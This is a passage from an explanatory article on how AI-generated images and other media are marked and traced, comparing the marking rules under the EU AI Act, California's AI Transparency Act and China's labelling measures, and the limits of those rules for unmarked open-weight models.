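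A signed record and a watermark are harder to forge together than either is alone, because copying a watermark doesn't help a forger create a valid signature. But both can still mislead in the same way, because a trivial edit with an AI tool that attaches both can make a real photograph look AI-generated.

The two ratios must also compare the same explanations. A's watermark is evidence that A's tool processed the image, while a match with B's fingerprint is evidence that B's model generated it. Both can be true, so it makes no sense to multiply the ratios or treat one result as cancelling the other.

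### What the law requires

Marking rules now apply in the EU, California and China, but not all of them require the mark to identify its source.

| Rules | In force since | Must the mark name its source? | Logging or fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | No, it only has to show that AI generated or altered the content | Optional |
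| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Yes, the provider and the AI system | Not required |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Yes, the provider, by name or code | Logs in one situation; no fingerprinting |

The EU duty covers text, images, audio and video. The European Commission says the duty concerns the content's artificial origin, not who created it, and that providers don't have to record each item's full history. The detector that reads a watermark may still reveal the provider.

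Most signatories of the EU code must apply two marks, signed metadata and a hidden watermark, to images, audio and video. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. The code encourages providers to include their name, the AI system's name and the time in the metadata, and allows them to add the model's version. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, found the code adequate for this purpose in July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*.

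The first draft of the EU's code required logging and perceptual hashing "where necessary", but the final version made both optional, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Testing for intrinsic fingerprints falls under what the code calls forensic detection, which is also optional. Bontcheva and colleagues write that such methods were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's quality requirements.

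Signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. One permitted solution is a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use. The journalist would then not have to try every provider's detector, and could often identify the likely provider before running one.

California's act applies to providers whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users, and it excludes text, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, providers must offer users a visible label and include a hidden disclosure whether or not the user wants one. AlgeriaTech's *A New Baseline for Generative AI Disclosure* reports that the hidden disclosure must contain the provider's name, an identifier for the AI system and the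 date. Providers must also offer a free detection tool. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that lawmakers were already considering amendments when the act took effect, so these details could change.

From 2028, an amendment to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* will also require makers of new cameras and phones to let users add a hidden disclosure that names the manufacturer. This should give more photographers a way to show that a picture is real if someone adds a forged AI watermark to it.

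China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* require providers to put a hidden label in each file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The label doesn't have to name the model. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Many outputs also need a visible label. A provider may omit it if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the content.

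### Open-weight models without marks

The EU's marking duty covers AI systems, including open-source ones, but not a model published on its own. Stability AI could therefore publish model weights without a watermark, but a company that built an image app on those weights and offered it in the EU would have to mark the app's pictures. The European Commission still encourages model developers to build in marking. The later phases of California's law also cover websites that offer model weights for download, according to National Law Review.

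None of these rules helps if someone runs an unmarked model on a private computer. The output carries no signed record or watermark, and no provider has a log of it. The intrinsic fingerprint is the only evidence in the output of which model produced it, and a regeneration test relies on the same kind of trace.

Open weights let an examiner keep a copy of the model and generate reference images even after the developer withdraws it. But someone trying to remove or forge the fingerprint can do the same, and the image may come from a private fine-tune. Evidence outside the image may then be more precise. In the Tennessee case, the app's server files or billing records could show exactly which model it used, if investigators can obtain them.
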